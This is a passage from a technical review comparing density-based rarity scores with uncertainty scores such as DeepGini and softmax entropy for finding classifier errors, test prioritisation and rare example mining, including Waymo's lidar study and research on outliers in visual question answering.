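They also tested whether the score detects errors, which matters more for a search than detecting out-of-distribution images. They had networks classify images with added noise, blur and other damage, and label every pixel in street scenes. The CARLA scenes come from a driving simulator, where the networks were trained on midday scenes and then tested at dusk and in rain. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones.

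| Score | CIFAR-10, damaged | CIFAR-100, damaged | Cityscapes streets, damaged | CARLA streets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax entropy | 78.2% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 67.3% | 63.5% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Feature density did worse than softmax entropy on all four, and in the simulator it did worse than chance. SNGP also uses spectral normalisation but takes its uncertainty from its predictions, and it roughly matched or beat softmax entropy throughout. The problem therefore seems to be using density to predict errors, not spectral normalisation. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain information irrelevant to whether a prediction is correct. For example, dusk may make a whole street look unfamiliar, including the parts the network still labels correctly.

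These results count against using density to find errors in general, but they are less decisive for natural adversarial examples. The tests include errors on ambiguous pixels and badly damaged images, which favours entropy. They don't show which score finds more of the clear pictures that a network confidently gets wrong.

Later researchers have kept parts of the method. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) also combines spectral normalisation with Gaussian density, and *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats feature collapse as an obstacle. Later evidence is less favourable to the claim that the method separates ignorance from ambiguity. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared many kinds of uncertainty estimate on ImageNet,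 including those from single deterministic networks. They found no existing approach that gives two estimates that each measure only one kind of uncertainty.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density doesn't determine which inputs are outliers, even if the features keep rare inputs apart from common ones and we know the density of the features exactly. Density depends on how we write down an object's measurements, but in their view whether the object is an outlier should not, just as the right label for a photograph doesn't depend on the file format.

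One dimension is enough to show this. Let a feature x lie between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x, so that values near 0 are sparse. Someone else records z = f(x) instead, where f is an increasing function. No information is lost, because x can be recovered from z. The change-of-variables formula used for flows gives the density of z as

p(x) / f′(x)

| Input | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
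| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

If we record x² instead of x, every input has the same density, so none is an outlier. Recording x⁴ makes the density ranking the reverse of the ranking for x. The inputs are the same in every case, and exactly 1% of them have an x below 0.1.

A linear change of coordinates divides every density by the same constant, so it can't change how inputs rank by density. Nonlinear changes can. Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing a single coordinate is enough to give the inputs any continuous densities that stay above some positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a typical point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Requiring the features to follow a standard Gaussian therefore doesn't help, and neither does testing for the typical set, because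 that test uses the same densities.

They also give the example of an image made almost entirely of nearly black pixels, in which a few white ones stand out. The white pixels are about a thousand times rarer, but the black ones are spread over a thousand times as many shades, so both have a density of about 0.001. A certain dark grey has a density of 0.0001. A search for low density would pick the grey pixels, which hardly anyone would notice, and miss the white ones.

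Le Lan and Dinh's mathematics is sound, but nobody ranks a pool in arbitrary coordinates. Anyone who chooses a particular network's features assumes that distances in that feature space reflect differences that matter. One can test this assumption by checking whether the inputs with low density in those features are ones that people have already identified as rare or misclassified. Flows trained on pixels failed such a test with house numbers, and flows trained on features did better. Le Lan and Dinh similarly ask researchers to state and justify the prior knowledge behind their choice. Whether an input is an outlier therefore always depends on the features used, and a photograph can be an outlier in ResNet-50's features but not in CLIP's.

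Another way to avoid this problem is to use the ratio of two densities. A change of coordinates divides both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the pool is spread evenly over x, the training density at x = 0.1 is 0.2 times the pool's. If we record x⁴ instead, the two densities are 50 and 250, and the ratio is still 0.2. Searching for a low ratio of training density to pool density finds kinds of input that are more common in the pool than in the training data. It would miss an input that is equally rare in both.

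Even with the coordinates fixed, the most accurate density doesn't always give the best ranking. Li and colleagues consider ordinary inputs from a Gaussian centred on 0 and foreign inputs from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for the ordinary inputs ranks inputs by distance from 0, so an ordinary input at −2 is ranked as just as suspicious as a foreign input at 2, and the AUROC is about 86%. A wrong model centred far below 0 ranks larger values as more suspicious and gets 92%.

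They found the same effect in the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. As they gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrices with the identity matrix, the Gaussians fit worse but detection steadily improved.

One should therefore choose an estimator by how well it ranks known rare inputs, not by how well it fits ordinary data. Bad models are still undesirable. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) describes a poorly specified model that gives its highest density to a very unusual point, much as a single Gaussian did with the value halfway between two classes.

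Such a test also has limits, because an estimator tuned to find costumed pedestrians might be poor at finding fog. When Li and colleagues kept only the principal components that best detected a given set of out-of-distribution images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But with one vision transformer, keeping the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist.

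### What people find in the sparsest regions

Some of the rarest inputs in any large pool are useless. A camera fault can produce a half-grey frame that resembles nothing in the training data and has no correct label. A good density score will tend to put such frames near the top of a list of outliers. Mukhoti and colleagues treat damaged CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution, and their score detected them better than the other single-network methods they tested. Slightly damaged images are acceptable in a search because people can still recognize what they show. Simple checks for blank or truncated files can remove many of the badly damaged ones.

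Wrong labels are common among the outliers that Carlini and colleagues found. One of the most extreme outliers among the MNIST 3s is a 9, and many of the outlying "shirts" in Fashion-MNIST are really T-shirts or dresses. The researchers call one group *memorised exceptions*. An ensemble is confident on these examples, presumably because its models learned them by heart, but they are outliers according to the measures based on class boundaries and private training. The group includes mislabelled and ambiguous images, such as sneakers that look like ankle boots, and makes up about 10% of the 5,000 most extreme outliers in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

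How useful the outliers are depends on how clean and how difficult the dataset is. A model trained on only the 5,000 most extreme MNIST outliers classified nearly 99% of test digits correctly. For CIFAR-10, the best 5,000 images to train on started at the 60th percentile, well away from the outliers, and gave 77% accuracy.

An advantage of density-based search is that it doesn't use the pool's labels, so a wrong label can't push an ordinary image to the top of the ranking. The measures of Carlini and colleagues depend on models trained on the labels, so they pick up mislabelled examples as well as unusual images.

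Unknown classes are harder to avoid, since a class with no training examples should be as rare as anything can be. Suppose half of the 1,000 sparsest inputs are usable (readable pictures of known classes), and the model gets 20% of these wrong. People would then find 100 natural adversarial examples. If 95% of the whole pool is usable and the model gets 8% of that wrong, a random 1,000 inputs would contain 76. The error rate among usable inputs is 2.5 times as high in the sparse region, but searching there finds only about a third more natural adversarial examples.

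### When the argument holds

The argument for density-based search holds under conditions that one can check separately:

- **The errors come from missing examples.** If so, adding a few labelled pictures of one rare kind to the training set should reduce errors on other pictures of that kind. If the errors come from a common misleading cue, a few pictures may change little.
- **The features record what makes the inputs unusual.** A linear classifier can test this by trying to separate known rare inputs from ordinary ones using their feature vectors. If it does no better than chance, a density score is unlikely to work.
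- **The estimator ranks known rare inputs near the top.** The test should include several kinds of rarity, because success with one may not carry over to another.
- **Enough of the top-ranked inputs are readable pictures of known classes.** Looking through a hundred of them gives a rough answer.

A small trial can test all of these conditions together. Suppose people label 300 inputs from the sparsest part of the pool and 300 chosen at random, and find 36 clear errors in the sparse sample and 12 in the random one. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, so the search works on that pool with that model. If the trial finds no difference, the separate checks are worth doing to find out which condition failed.

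ImageNet-A allows a more direct test of whether natural adversarial examples are outliers. Using features from a network that wasn't used to filter the dataset, the test would compare the density around ImageNet-A photographs with the density around correctly classified photographs from the same 200 classes. If most ImageNet-A photographs fell within the range of the correctly classified ones, then natural adversarial examples would not usually have low density in those features.

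## Choosing test inputs that expose errors

Software engineers study a very similar task to the search for natural adversarial examples, called *test input prioritisation*. The aim is to order a large unlabelled test set so that the inputs a trained classifier gets wrong are labelled first. Researchers can compare rarity and label uncertainty directly by ranking the same test set with each and measuring how early the errors appear.

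### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed the main rarity score in this literature, *surprise adequacy*, in 2019. It measures how much a network's internal activations for a test input differ from those for the training data. In practice the activations usually come from one or a few hidden layers, so they form a feature vector v. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, describe three main forms:

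- **Likelihood-based surprise** is −log p̂(v), where p̂ is a kernel density estimate fitted to the training vectors.
- **Distance-based surprise** is the ratio ‖v − a‖ / ‖a − b‖. Here a is the nearest training vector from the class that the network predicts, and b is the training vector nearest to a from any other class.
- **Mahalanobis surprise** is the Mahalanobis distance from the training vectors.

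For the first and third forms, testers often fit a separate model to each class and use the one for the predicted class.

In the earlier example with one feature, class A has the training values 0, 0.5 and 1, and class B has 9, 9.5 and 10. If the network assigns the value 5 to class A, then a is 1 and b is 9, and the surprise is 4/8, or 0.5. If it assigns 8 to class A, the surprise rises to 7/8, because 8 is far from class A and close to class B. If it assigns 8 to class B, the surprise is only 1/8. Distance-based surprise therefore depends both on how rare an input is and on whether the predicted label fits the neighbours. A density estimate for all the data doesn't consider the label.

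Testers of ordinary software often measure coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that a set of tests runs. *Surprise coverage* applies this idea to neural networks. It divides the range of surprise values into equal buckets, often 1,000, and measures the share that contain at least one test. To rank tests, a tester repeatedly picks one that fills an empty bucket. A moderately surprising input therefore counts as much as an extremely surprising one, and the method soon runs out of buckets to fill. In one experiment on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, 531 digits were enough to fill every bucket that the test set could reach with distance-based surprise, so the order of the other 9,469 was arbitrary.

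### DeepGini

That experiment comes from Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, who proposed a much simpler score based on label uncertainty. It is one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities:

DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

This score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the predicted probabilities differ. For the photograph with probabilities of 87% for dog, 12% for wolf and 2% for sofa, it is 1 − (0.87² + 0.12² + 0.02²), or about 0.23. For a photograph with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, it is 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04), or 0.64, so people would label the second photograph first. The score reaches its minimum and maximum for the same predictions as entropy does.

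DeepGini needs no training data and no feature vectors. It also can't find a confident mistake, for the same reason that entropy can't.

### Scoring an ordering of tests

The usual measure is the *average percentage of faults detected* (APFD), where each misclassified input counts as a fault. If n tests contain k errors at positions o₁ to o_k, then

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + o_k) / (kn) + 1/(2n)

Suppose a model gets only the four outliers wrong in the earlier ranking of ten images. Their positions are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which add up to 15, so the APFD is 1 − 15/40 + 1/20, or 67.5%. A perfect ordering would get 80%, the worst would get 20%, and random orderings would average 50%.

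The best possible APFD is 1 − k/(2n), so no ordering can get close to 100% when a model makes many errors. Feng and colleagues therefore rescale the APFD so that the worst ordering gets 0% and the best gets 100%. The rescaled APFD always equals the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones, and both are 79% for the ranking of ten. On the MNIST test set, DeepGini got 98.4% on this scale, and both kinds of surprise coverage they tested got 65.8%.

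### A replication with 32,200 models

Weiss and Tonella tested this result with their own code. Their four case studies were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the sentiment of film reviews from IMDB. Each had an ordinary test set and a shifted one, for a total of eight. Because chance during training can affect the results, they trained 100 networks per case study. The retrained versions brought the total to 32,200 networks.

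The shifted sets contained the ordinary inputs plus corrupted copies, such as images with noise or blur and reviews with typing errors. Feng and colleagues had used perturbed adversarial examples instead. Weiss and Tonella consider those unfair to the rival methods, because an attack that makes the smallest possible change often gives the wrong label only a slightly higher score than the right one, which DeepGini easily detects.

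One study compared DeepGini with 38 other methods. The tables give the average APFD for the most relevant methods. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how often the answer changes.

**Ordinary test sets**

| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| Top softmax probability | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% |
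| Margin | 98.2% | 86.3% | 70.6% | 73.5% |
| Entropy | 98.2% | 86.0% | 71.0% | 73.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.4% | 83.7% | – | 60.4% |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 89.9% | 64.3% | 56.1% | 65.8% |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 87.5% | 61.0% | 49.8% | 55.8% |

**Shifted test sets**

| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
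| DeepGini | 87.8% | 72.4% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| Top softmax probability | 88.1% | 72.3% | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| Margin | 88.6% | 71.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Entropy | 87.3% | 72.5% | 69.0% | 68.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.6% | 73.1% | – | 56.6% |
| Distance-based surprise | 69.7% | 71.5% | 57.9% | 65.2% |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 68.6% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 64.1% |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 65.1% | 64.3% | 47.3% | 56.1% |

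DeepGini beat surprise coverage everywhere, as Feng and colleagues had found. But much of surprise coverage's weakness comes from its use of buckets. On ordinary MNIST digits, surprise coverage scored roughly 65%, while ranking the same inputs from most to least surprising scored 87.5% or more with the three forms in the table. The raw surprise scores are therefore a better basis for judging rarity as a search method.

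Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DeepGini, the top softmax probability and entropy after correcting for the 741 pairwise comparisons among 39 methods. On IMDB, the three scores rank inputs in the same order because there are only two classes. The softmax scores outperformed surprise, and the difference was statistically significant and large.

The softmax scores are also faster to compute. Ranking an MNIST test set took one or two seconds with DeepGini, a minute with Mahalanobis surprise and more than 17 minutes with distance-based surprise.

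### Why uncertainty does so well

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set, so it contains few rare inputs. Most of its errors are likely to lie near *decision boundaries*, where the predicted label changes and the top two class probabilities are close. This is why selecting uncertain inputs found far more errors than selecting rare ones in the earlier example with two Gaussian classes.

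Distance-based surprise narrowed the gap on only two of the four shifted test sets and fell further behind on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though shifted sets might seem to favor a score based on rarity. The accuracies that Weiss and Tonella report suggest why. Their MNIST networks were right on 99.2% of the ordinary digits and 93.7% of the shifted set, half of which is corrupted, so they classified about 88% of the corrupted digits correctly. A score that put every corrupted digit ahead of every ordinary one, but ordered the corrupted digits at random, would have an APFD of about 72%, slightly better than distance-based surprise and far below DeepGini. On CIFAR-10, where corruption adds fewer errors, such a score would get only about 53%.

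Like the business reviews that the film-review classifier handled well, most of the corrupted inputs are unusual but correctly classified.

### What the measure hides

The APFD gives every error the same weight, so a ranking can score well while placing the errors that matter most to a search near the end. Suppose a test set has 10,000 inputs and 500 errors. One ranking puts 460 of the errors at position 700 on average and the other 40, which are confident mistakes, around position 9,000. Its APFD is 86.4%. A second ranking puts errors of both kinds at position 1,400 on average, and its APFD is 86.0%. The first ranking scores higher, but a team that used it to choose the top 3,000 inputs to label would find few or none of the confident mistakes.

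The measure also counts errors on unreadable digits and corrupted images, which are not natural adversarial examples. So these experiments are good evidence about errors in general, but only indirect evidence about clear, unaltered pictures that a model gets wrong.

Finally, the APFD doesn't account for repeated errors of the same kind. If a network misreads every 7 that has a crossbar, 50 such digits at the top of the ranking count as 50 successes, although the first few would have revealed the problem.

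### Adding diversity

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, argue that testers should count distinct causes of error instead. They estimate these by clustering all the misclassified images in a test set, using features from VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, together with each image's true and predicted class. Each cluster counts as one fault. If a selection S reveals |F_S| of the |F| faults in the whole test set, its *fault detection rate* is

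|F_S| / min(|S|, |F|)

Ten inputs that reveal all four faults in a test set score 100%. Three inputs that reveal only one of the four score 33%.

Their selection method, DeepGD, looks for a set of inputs with a high average DeepGini score and high *geometric diversity*. If the rows of a matrix F are the VGG-16 feature vectors of the selected images, the diversity is

det(F Fᵀ)

This is the squared volume of the shape the vectors span. For two vectors of length one, it is 1 if they are at right angles and only 0.03 if they are 10 degrees apart, so adding a near-duplicate contributes almost nothing.

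No single set is usually best on both counts, so DeepGD uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 700 random sets and improves them over 300 rounds:

1. Combine pairs of sets, bringing their most uncertain inputs together.
2. In some of the new sets, replace a few inputs that have low uncertainty and add little diversity.
3. Keep the sets that do best on uncertainty and diversity.

At the end, it considers the sets that no other set beats on both measures and chooses the one whose scores are closest to the best score found on each measure.

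The researchers tested DeepGD on six dataset-network pairs, with budgets of 100, 300 and 500 labels. The table shows fault detection rates averaged over the six pairs.

| Selection method | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepGD | 47% | 58% | 72% |
| Top softmax probability | 44% | 56% | 70% |
| DeepGini | 42% | 54% | 68% |
| Distance-based surprise | 30% | 43% | 56% |
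| Likelihood-based surprise | 27% | 39% | 49% |
| Random | 12% | 21% | 31% |

Selecting inputs by surprise still finds fewer distinct faults than selecting by uncertainty, so repeated errors don't explain uncertainty's lead. DeepGD scores two or three points higher than plain softmax confidence, but even this small gain needs some caution. DeepGD spreads its choices out in VGG-16's feature space, and faults are counted as clusters in the same features, which may favour it. The networks also misclassified 12% to 17% of the test images, partly because Aghababaeyan and colleagues deliberately undertrained some of them.

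Diversity is also different from rarity. Geometric diversity measures how far apart the chosen inputs are and does not use the training data, so a diverse selection can come entirely from regions crowded with training data. Diversity helps a search by preventing one kind of input from using up the labelling budget. One could combine it with a density score as easily as with DeepGini.

### Whether a test is valid

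Testers often generate new inputs by altering existing ones, and the new inputs usually keep the original labels. This can produce false errors. If a 6 is turned upside down, a network that answers "9" is right but is marked wrong. The corrupted film reviews in Weiss and Tonella's study have a similar weakness, because some words are replaced with others that start with the same three letters. If "excellent" becomes "excessive", a review may no longer be positive although its label hasn't changed.

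*Cats Are Not Fish* (Berend et al., 2020) calls for deep-learning testing to consider whether inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). A tester can run an OOD detector on every generated input and discard those that score above a threshold, on the grounds that a model's answer to a meaningless picture reveals little about the model's quality.

As in a search for rare inputs, though, a detector also discards valid inputs that look unusual. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 generated images are meaningless, and the network misclassifies 300 of the valid ones, 150 of which look unusual. A detector that rejects 90% of the meaningless images and 60% of the unusual errors would remove 900 meaningless images, but also 90 of the 300 errors. That loss may be acceptable for generated inputs, because many can be invalid and a person would otherwise have to check each one.

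### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*TopoMap* (2025) still sorts existing methods into the same families of uncertainty, surprise and coverage. Two newer methods each combine several signals, and their tests show in more detail what rarity contributes.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, estimate the density of each class from the distance to its nearest training vectors. Their method, DuFP, computes two scores from these densities. *Ambiguity* is the estimated probability of the strongest rival class divided by that of the predicted class. *Atypicality* is one divided by the density of the predicted class at that point. After taking logarithms and scaling both scores to run from 0 to 1, DuFP adds them with weights:

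(1 − λ) · ambiguity + λ · atypicality

They tested it on four image datasets and two text datasets, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version. DuFP had the best APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and the second best in the other four. Its average lead over DeepGini was 2.4 points on ordinary data and 1.5 points on corrupted data.

The APFD typically rose and then fell as λ increased from zero, so some atypicality helped but ambiguity was the main signal. The researchers used validation data to choose a λ of 0.2 for most datasets but only 0.01 for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where they think each class's feature space is too sparsely filled. Atypicality alone doesn't explain DuFP's lead over DeepGini, because DuFP's ambiguity score also uses neighbours in feature space, while DeepGini uses only the softmax output.

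The 23 methods compared with DuFP included six versions of surprise, most of which scored close to 50%. But Li and colleagues ran them as surprise coverage, so these results mainly confirm that dividing surprise scores into buckets works badly.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, compared likelihood-based and distance-based surprise with softmax scores on 14 pairs of datasets and networks. Their method, NCIP, uses about 30 copies of the network saved during training. It ranks an input highly if the earlier copies' predictions differ a lot from the final network's, or if the final network's margin is small. This resembles measuring disagreement in an ensemble without having to train several networks, but it works only if someone kept the copies.

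They score each ordering by the ratio of the area under its curve of errors found to the area for a perfect ordering. A perfect ordering gets 100%, and a random one gets more than 50% if errors are common. The table shows the average results over the 14 pairs on unaltered test sets.

| Score | Whole ranking | First 500 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NCIP | 90.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepGini | 88.3% | 64.7% |
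| Distance-based surprise | 87.8% | 62.1% |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 79.9% | 57.2% |
| Random | 55.6% | 16.5% |

Over the whole ranking, distance-based surprise performs very close to DeepGini and beats it on six of the 14 pairs, by at most 0.4 points. Among the first 500 inputs, which matter most when labels are expensive, DeepGini does better on all 14 pairs.

Surprise does much better in Liu and colleagues' tests than in Weiss and Tonella's, perhaps because the network was better. Weiss and Tonella's CIFAR-10 networks classified only 69% of images correctly. If their figures are not rescaled, they convert to AUROCs of about 66% for distance-based surprise and 80% for DeepGini. Liu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with 95.5% accuracy, and both scores reached an AUROC of about 94%. A network that separates the classes well probably also gives more meaningful distances, so results from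 weak networks may understate how well feature-space methods can work.

Liu and colleagues also counted kinds of error, treating each pair of true and predicted labels as one kind. With a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 and a budget of 5% of the test set, NCIP found 374 kinds and DeepGini found 360. Ranking by uncertainty can evidently find a wide variety of errors when there are many classes, even though it ignores diversity.

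## Mining rare examples for retraining

Labelling an error helps retraining only if the model can learn from it, so a ranking that puts errors near the top can still be a poor way to choose training data. Jiang and colleagues designed Waymo's rare example mining to find rare objects and avoid objects that are merely hard to see.

### Scoring vehicles by density

Their detector uses *lidar*, a laser scanner that measures points on the surrounding surfaces, and draws a three-dimensional box around each vehicle. Class counts can't show which vehicles are rare, because a flatbed trailer and a family car both have the label "vehicle". Entropy and margin are of limited use too, since they depend on class probabilities and much of a detector's task is placing the box. After training the detector on the labelled recordings, Jiang and colleagues therefore score each object it finds by density:

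1. For each predicted box, crop the matching part of the detector's last feature map, a bird's-eye view of the scene, and keep the largest value of each feature inside the crop.
2. Reduce the resulting vector to 10 numbers with principal component analysis, and divide each number by its standard deviation.
3. Fit a normalizing flow to these short vectors, and rank the objects by negative log density.

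Keeping only ten directions saves computation but may discard the one in which an unusual vehicle stands out. They train the flow for 100 passes over the data, whereas Cook and colleagues stopped after one because longer training hurt detection. But the two flows differ a lot, and longer training probably does less harm to a flow trained on vectors of ten numbers.

The amount of labelling work depends on the number of tracks, because the labelling tools are built to follow an object through a whole recording. A labeller takes the highest-scoring box, checks that it contains a real object, and labels that object's track. The system then deletes every detection that overlaps the track and moves on to the next box, until the labelling budget runs out. A strange truck that appears in 200 frames therefore uses one label instead of 200. A stronger detector, which combines five frames at a time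 and learns from the same labelled recordings, labels everything else automatically.

### Disagreement without the hard cases

The second method uses an ensemble of five detectors that differ only in their random starting weights. Detector j gives an object the score s_j, or zero if it misses the object, and the disagreement is the variance of the scores:

v = (1/5) Σ_j (s_j − s̄)²

where s̄ is their average. If three detectors give a vehicle 0.9 and two miss it, v is 0.19. Disagreement can be high for rare and hard objects alike, so Jiang and colleagues set the score to zero unless the object has more than 200 laser points and is less than 50 metres away. They also apply this filter to the density ranking, which gives a third method.

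*HeAL3D* (Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp, 2025) uses the same two quantities, distance and number of points, to help estimate an object's uncertainty rather than to exclude objects. On KITTI, a driving dataset, the method matched a fully labelled baseline using 24% of the samples.

### Which tracks each method found

Jiang and colleagues ran their experiments on the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each. They kept the labels for a random 10% of the training recordings and hid the rest. Each method then selected 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those in the remaining 90% of recordings. To check rarity, the researchers counted vehicles whose longest side exceeds 7 metres. Regular vehicles, between 3 and 7 metres, make up 96.18% of the total.

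| Selection | Share of large vehicles | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 2.60% | 33 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 13.72% | 174 |
| Ensemble disagreement, filtered | 24.61% | 312 |
| Density | 30.60% | 388 |
| Density, filtered | 31.86% | 404 |

The filter nearly doubled the share for the ensemble but hardly changed it for density, which suggests that the density ranking contained few hard objects to begin with. Part of the ensemble's gain may come from vehicle size. A long truck reflects more laser points than a car at the same distance, so requiring 200 points favours large vehicles even if it does not separate rare objects from hard ones.

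### Accuracy after retraining

The next table gives the retrained detectors' average precision, counting a box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. The second column shows what each detector learned from, which matters for a fair comparison because some had labels from the automatic labeller and others had only their own earlier predictions on unlabelled tracks.

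| Tracks that people labelled in the pool | Labels for the other tracks | Regular | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Detector's own | 86.4% | 35.0% |
| Random | Detector's own | 88.1% | 35.5% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Detector's own | 87.9% | 35.3% |
| Actual errors (oracle) | Detector's own | 87.5% | 34.1% |
| Largest predicted boxes | Detector's own | 87.1% | 49.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement, filtered | Detector's own | 89.3% | 47.8% |
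| Density | Detector's own | 88.8% | 48.3% |
| Truly large vehicles (oracle) | Detector's own | 87.5% | 58.3% |
| None | Automatic labeller | 91.0% | 41.9% |
| Density | Automatic labeller | 91.3% | 53.3% |
| Density, filtered | Automatic labeller | 90.9% | 57.1% |
| All | None needed | 90.0% | 60.2% |

Density selection raised accuracy on large vehicles by 13 percentage points over a detector that used the pool without new human labels, while random selection raised it by half a point. Plain ensemble disagreement did no better than random selection, although it found five times as many large vehicles. Many of those may have been too distant or too sparsely scanned to improve the detector much.

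The two oracles use the hidden labels to select data, so nobody could use them in practice. The first picks tracks where the detector's box fitted badly or its confidence was low, and it did slightly worse than random selection on both groups. Finding all of a detector's errors would therefore be of little use for retraining if one labelled the worst first. Jiang and colleagues conclude that mining by error favours difficult objects, which don't improve the model.

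This doesn't show whether natural adversarial examples are useful for retraining, because they are clear by definition, while the oracle selected a mix of clear errors and errors on barely visible objects. A fairer test would also apply the filter for distance and laser points to the oracle's choices, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

Doubling the budget to 6% of the pool raised accuracy on large vehicles to 61.2%, slightly above the fully labelled detector, while using about 16% of the human labels. When predicted boxes had to meet a stricter overlap threshold of 0.7, the mined detectors fell short of full labelling on large vehicles, scoring between 41.5% and 44.3% at the three budgets tested, compared with 45.8%. The 30.97% gain for rare objects reported in the abstract is a relative increase over a baseline of 43.59%.

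### Size is only a proxy

When the detector labelled the other tracks itself, choosing the largest predicted boxes did better on large vehicles than either density or the filtered ensemble. This is unsurprising, since the method selects for size and the test measures performance on large vehicles. On regular vehicles it did worse than random selection, while density did slightly better. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that size misses other kinds of rarity, but the table can't show which kinds the density score found.

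Their experiment on pedestrians avoids the proxy but has a different weakness. They define the rare group as the 5% of pedestrians with the lowest density, so the flow helps choose the training data and also define the test. With 10% of the pool's tracks labelled, filtered density selection reached 6.0% on this group, against 3.8% for random selection and 11.1% for full labelling. The relative gain over random selection is large, but even the detector trained with full labelling fails on most of these pedestrians. Some may be of kinds that the whole dataset hardly covers, and others may be labelling errors.

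When the researchers ranked the dataset's own labelled vehicle boxes by rarity, the top of the list included trucks, flatbed trailers, a loading ramp and a motorcycle under a trailer. It also included a few mislabelled boxes, some of which seem to contain traffic cones. During mining, the labeller should catch many such errors before they reach the training set.

The most general evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who sorted all vehicles by density, divided them into groups of 2% and measured recall in each. Every detector they tested missed more vehicles in the sparser groups, and mining improved recall there. The flow also gave lower densities to vehicles from Kirkland, a mostly rainy area outside the training set. Density in this feature space therefore probably tracks more than vehicle length.

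### Outliers that a model can't learn

Waymo's method works because training a detector on more trucks makes it better at detecting them. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) studied *visual question answering*, where the model learns almost nothing from many unusual examples. In this task, a model receives a picture and a question about it, such as "What is the first word on the black car?", and chooses an answer from a list.

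The study tested eight selection methods with five models on four datasets. The largest datasets were GQA, with a pool of 900,000 questions, and VQA-2, with 400,000. The other two were small subsets of VQA-2 about sports and food. Each had only 20 possible answers, which helped check whether the long list of answers was to blame. Each run started with 5% to 50% of the pool labelled and added another 10% per round. The selection methods included low confidence, entropy, disagreement and a diversity method called Core-Set, which picks examples from parts of feature space far from any labelled example.

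Almost none of the selection methods beat random selection, and some did worse. Starting with half of VQA-2 labelled didn't help either, though labelling all of the other half improved accuracy by only 2%.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer after each pass. The average of these probabilities shows how well the model learned a question, and their spread shows how much the probability varied between passes. For 25% to 30% of the questions, both were low, so the model barely improved on them and still got them wrong at the end of training. The selection methods chose such questions early and turned to easier ones only when the hard ones ran out.

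The researchers call these questions *collective outliers*, because they form groups that differ from the rest of the data. They read 100 randomly chosen outliers from each of the two large datasets, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. In VQA-2, the questions required outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car's bonnet stands for, or the ability to read text in the picture. In GQA, they either were too vague ("What is on the shelf?", when there are several things) or needed several steps of reasoning.

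Removing the outliers from the pool restored the benefit of active learning. The researchers ranked all questions by the product of average confidence and spread, and deleted those with the lowest values. After they deleted half of the pool, the selection methods used labels up to two to three times as efficiently as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they deleted 25%, and smaller still at 10%. Collective outliers make up well under half of the pool, so deleting half must also have removed many questions that were only difficult. The ranking also requires the answers to the whole pool, so it can diagnose the problem but isn't a usable method for active learning.

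These results are mainly evidence against selecting examples by uncertainty, which most of the eight methods do. None of the methods estimated density, but Core-Set comes close, since it selects examples far from all labelled ones, and these are outliers by nearest-neighbour distance. However, a group that makes up a tenth of the pool isn't rare, and a density model fitted to the pool might well rank it as ordinary.

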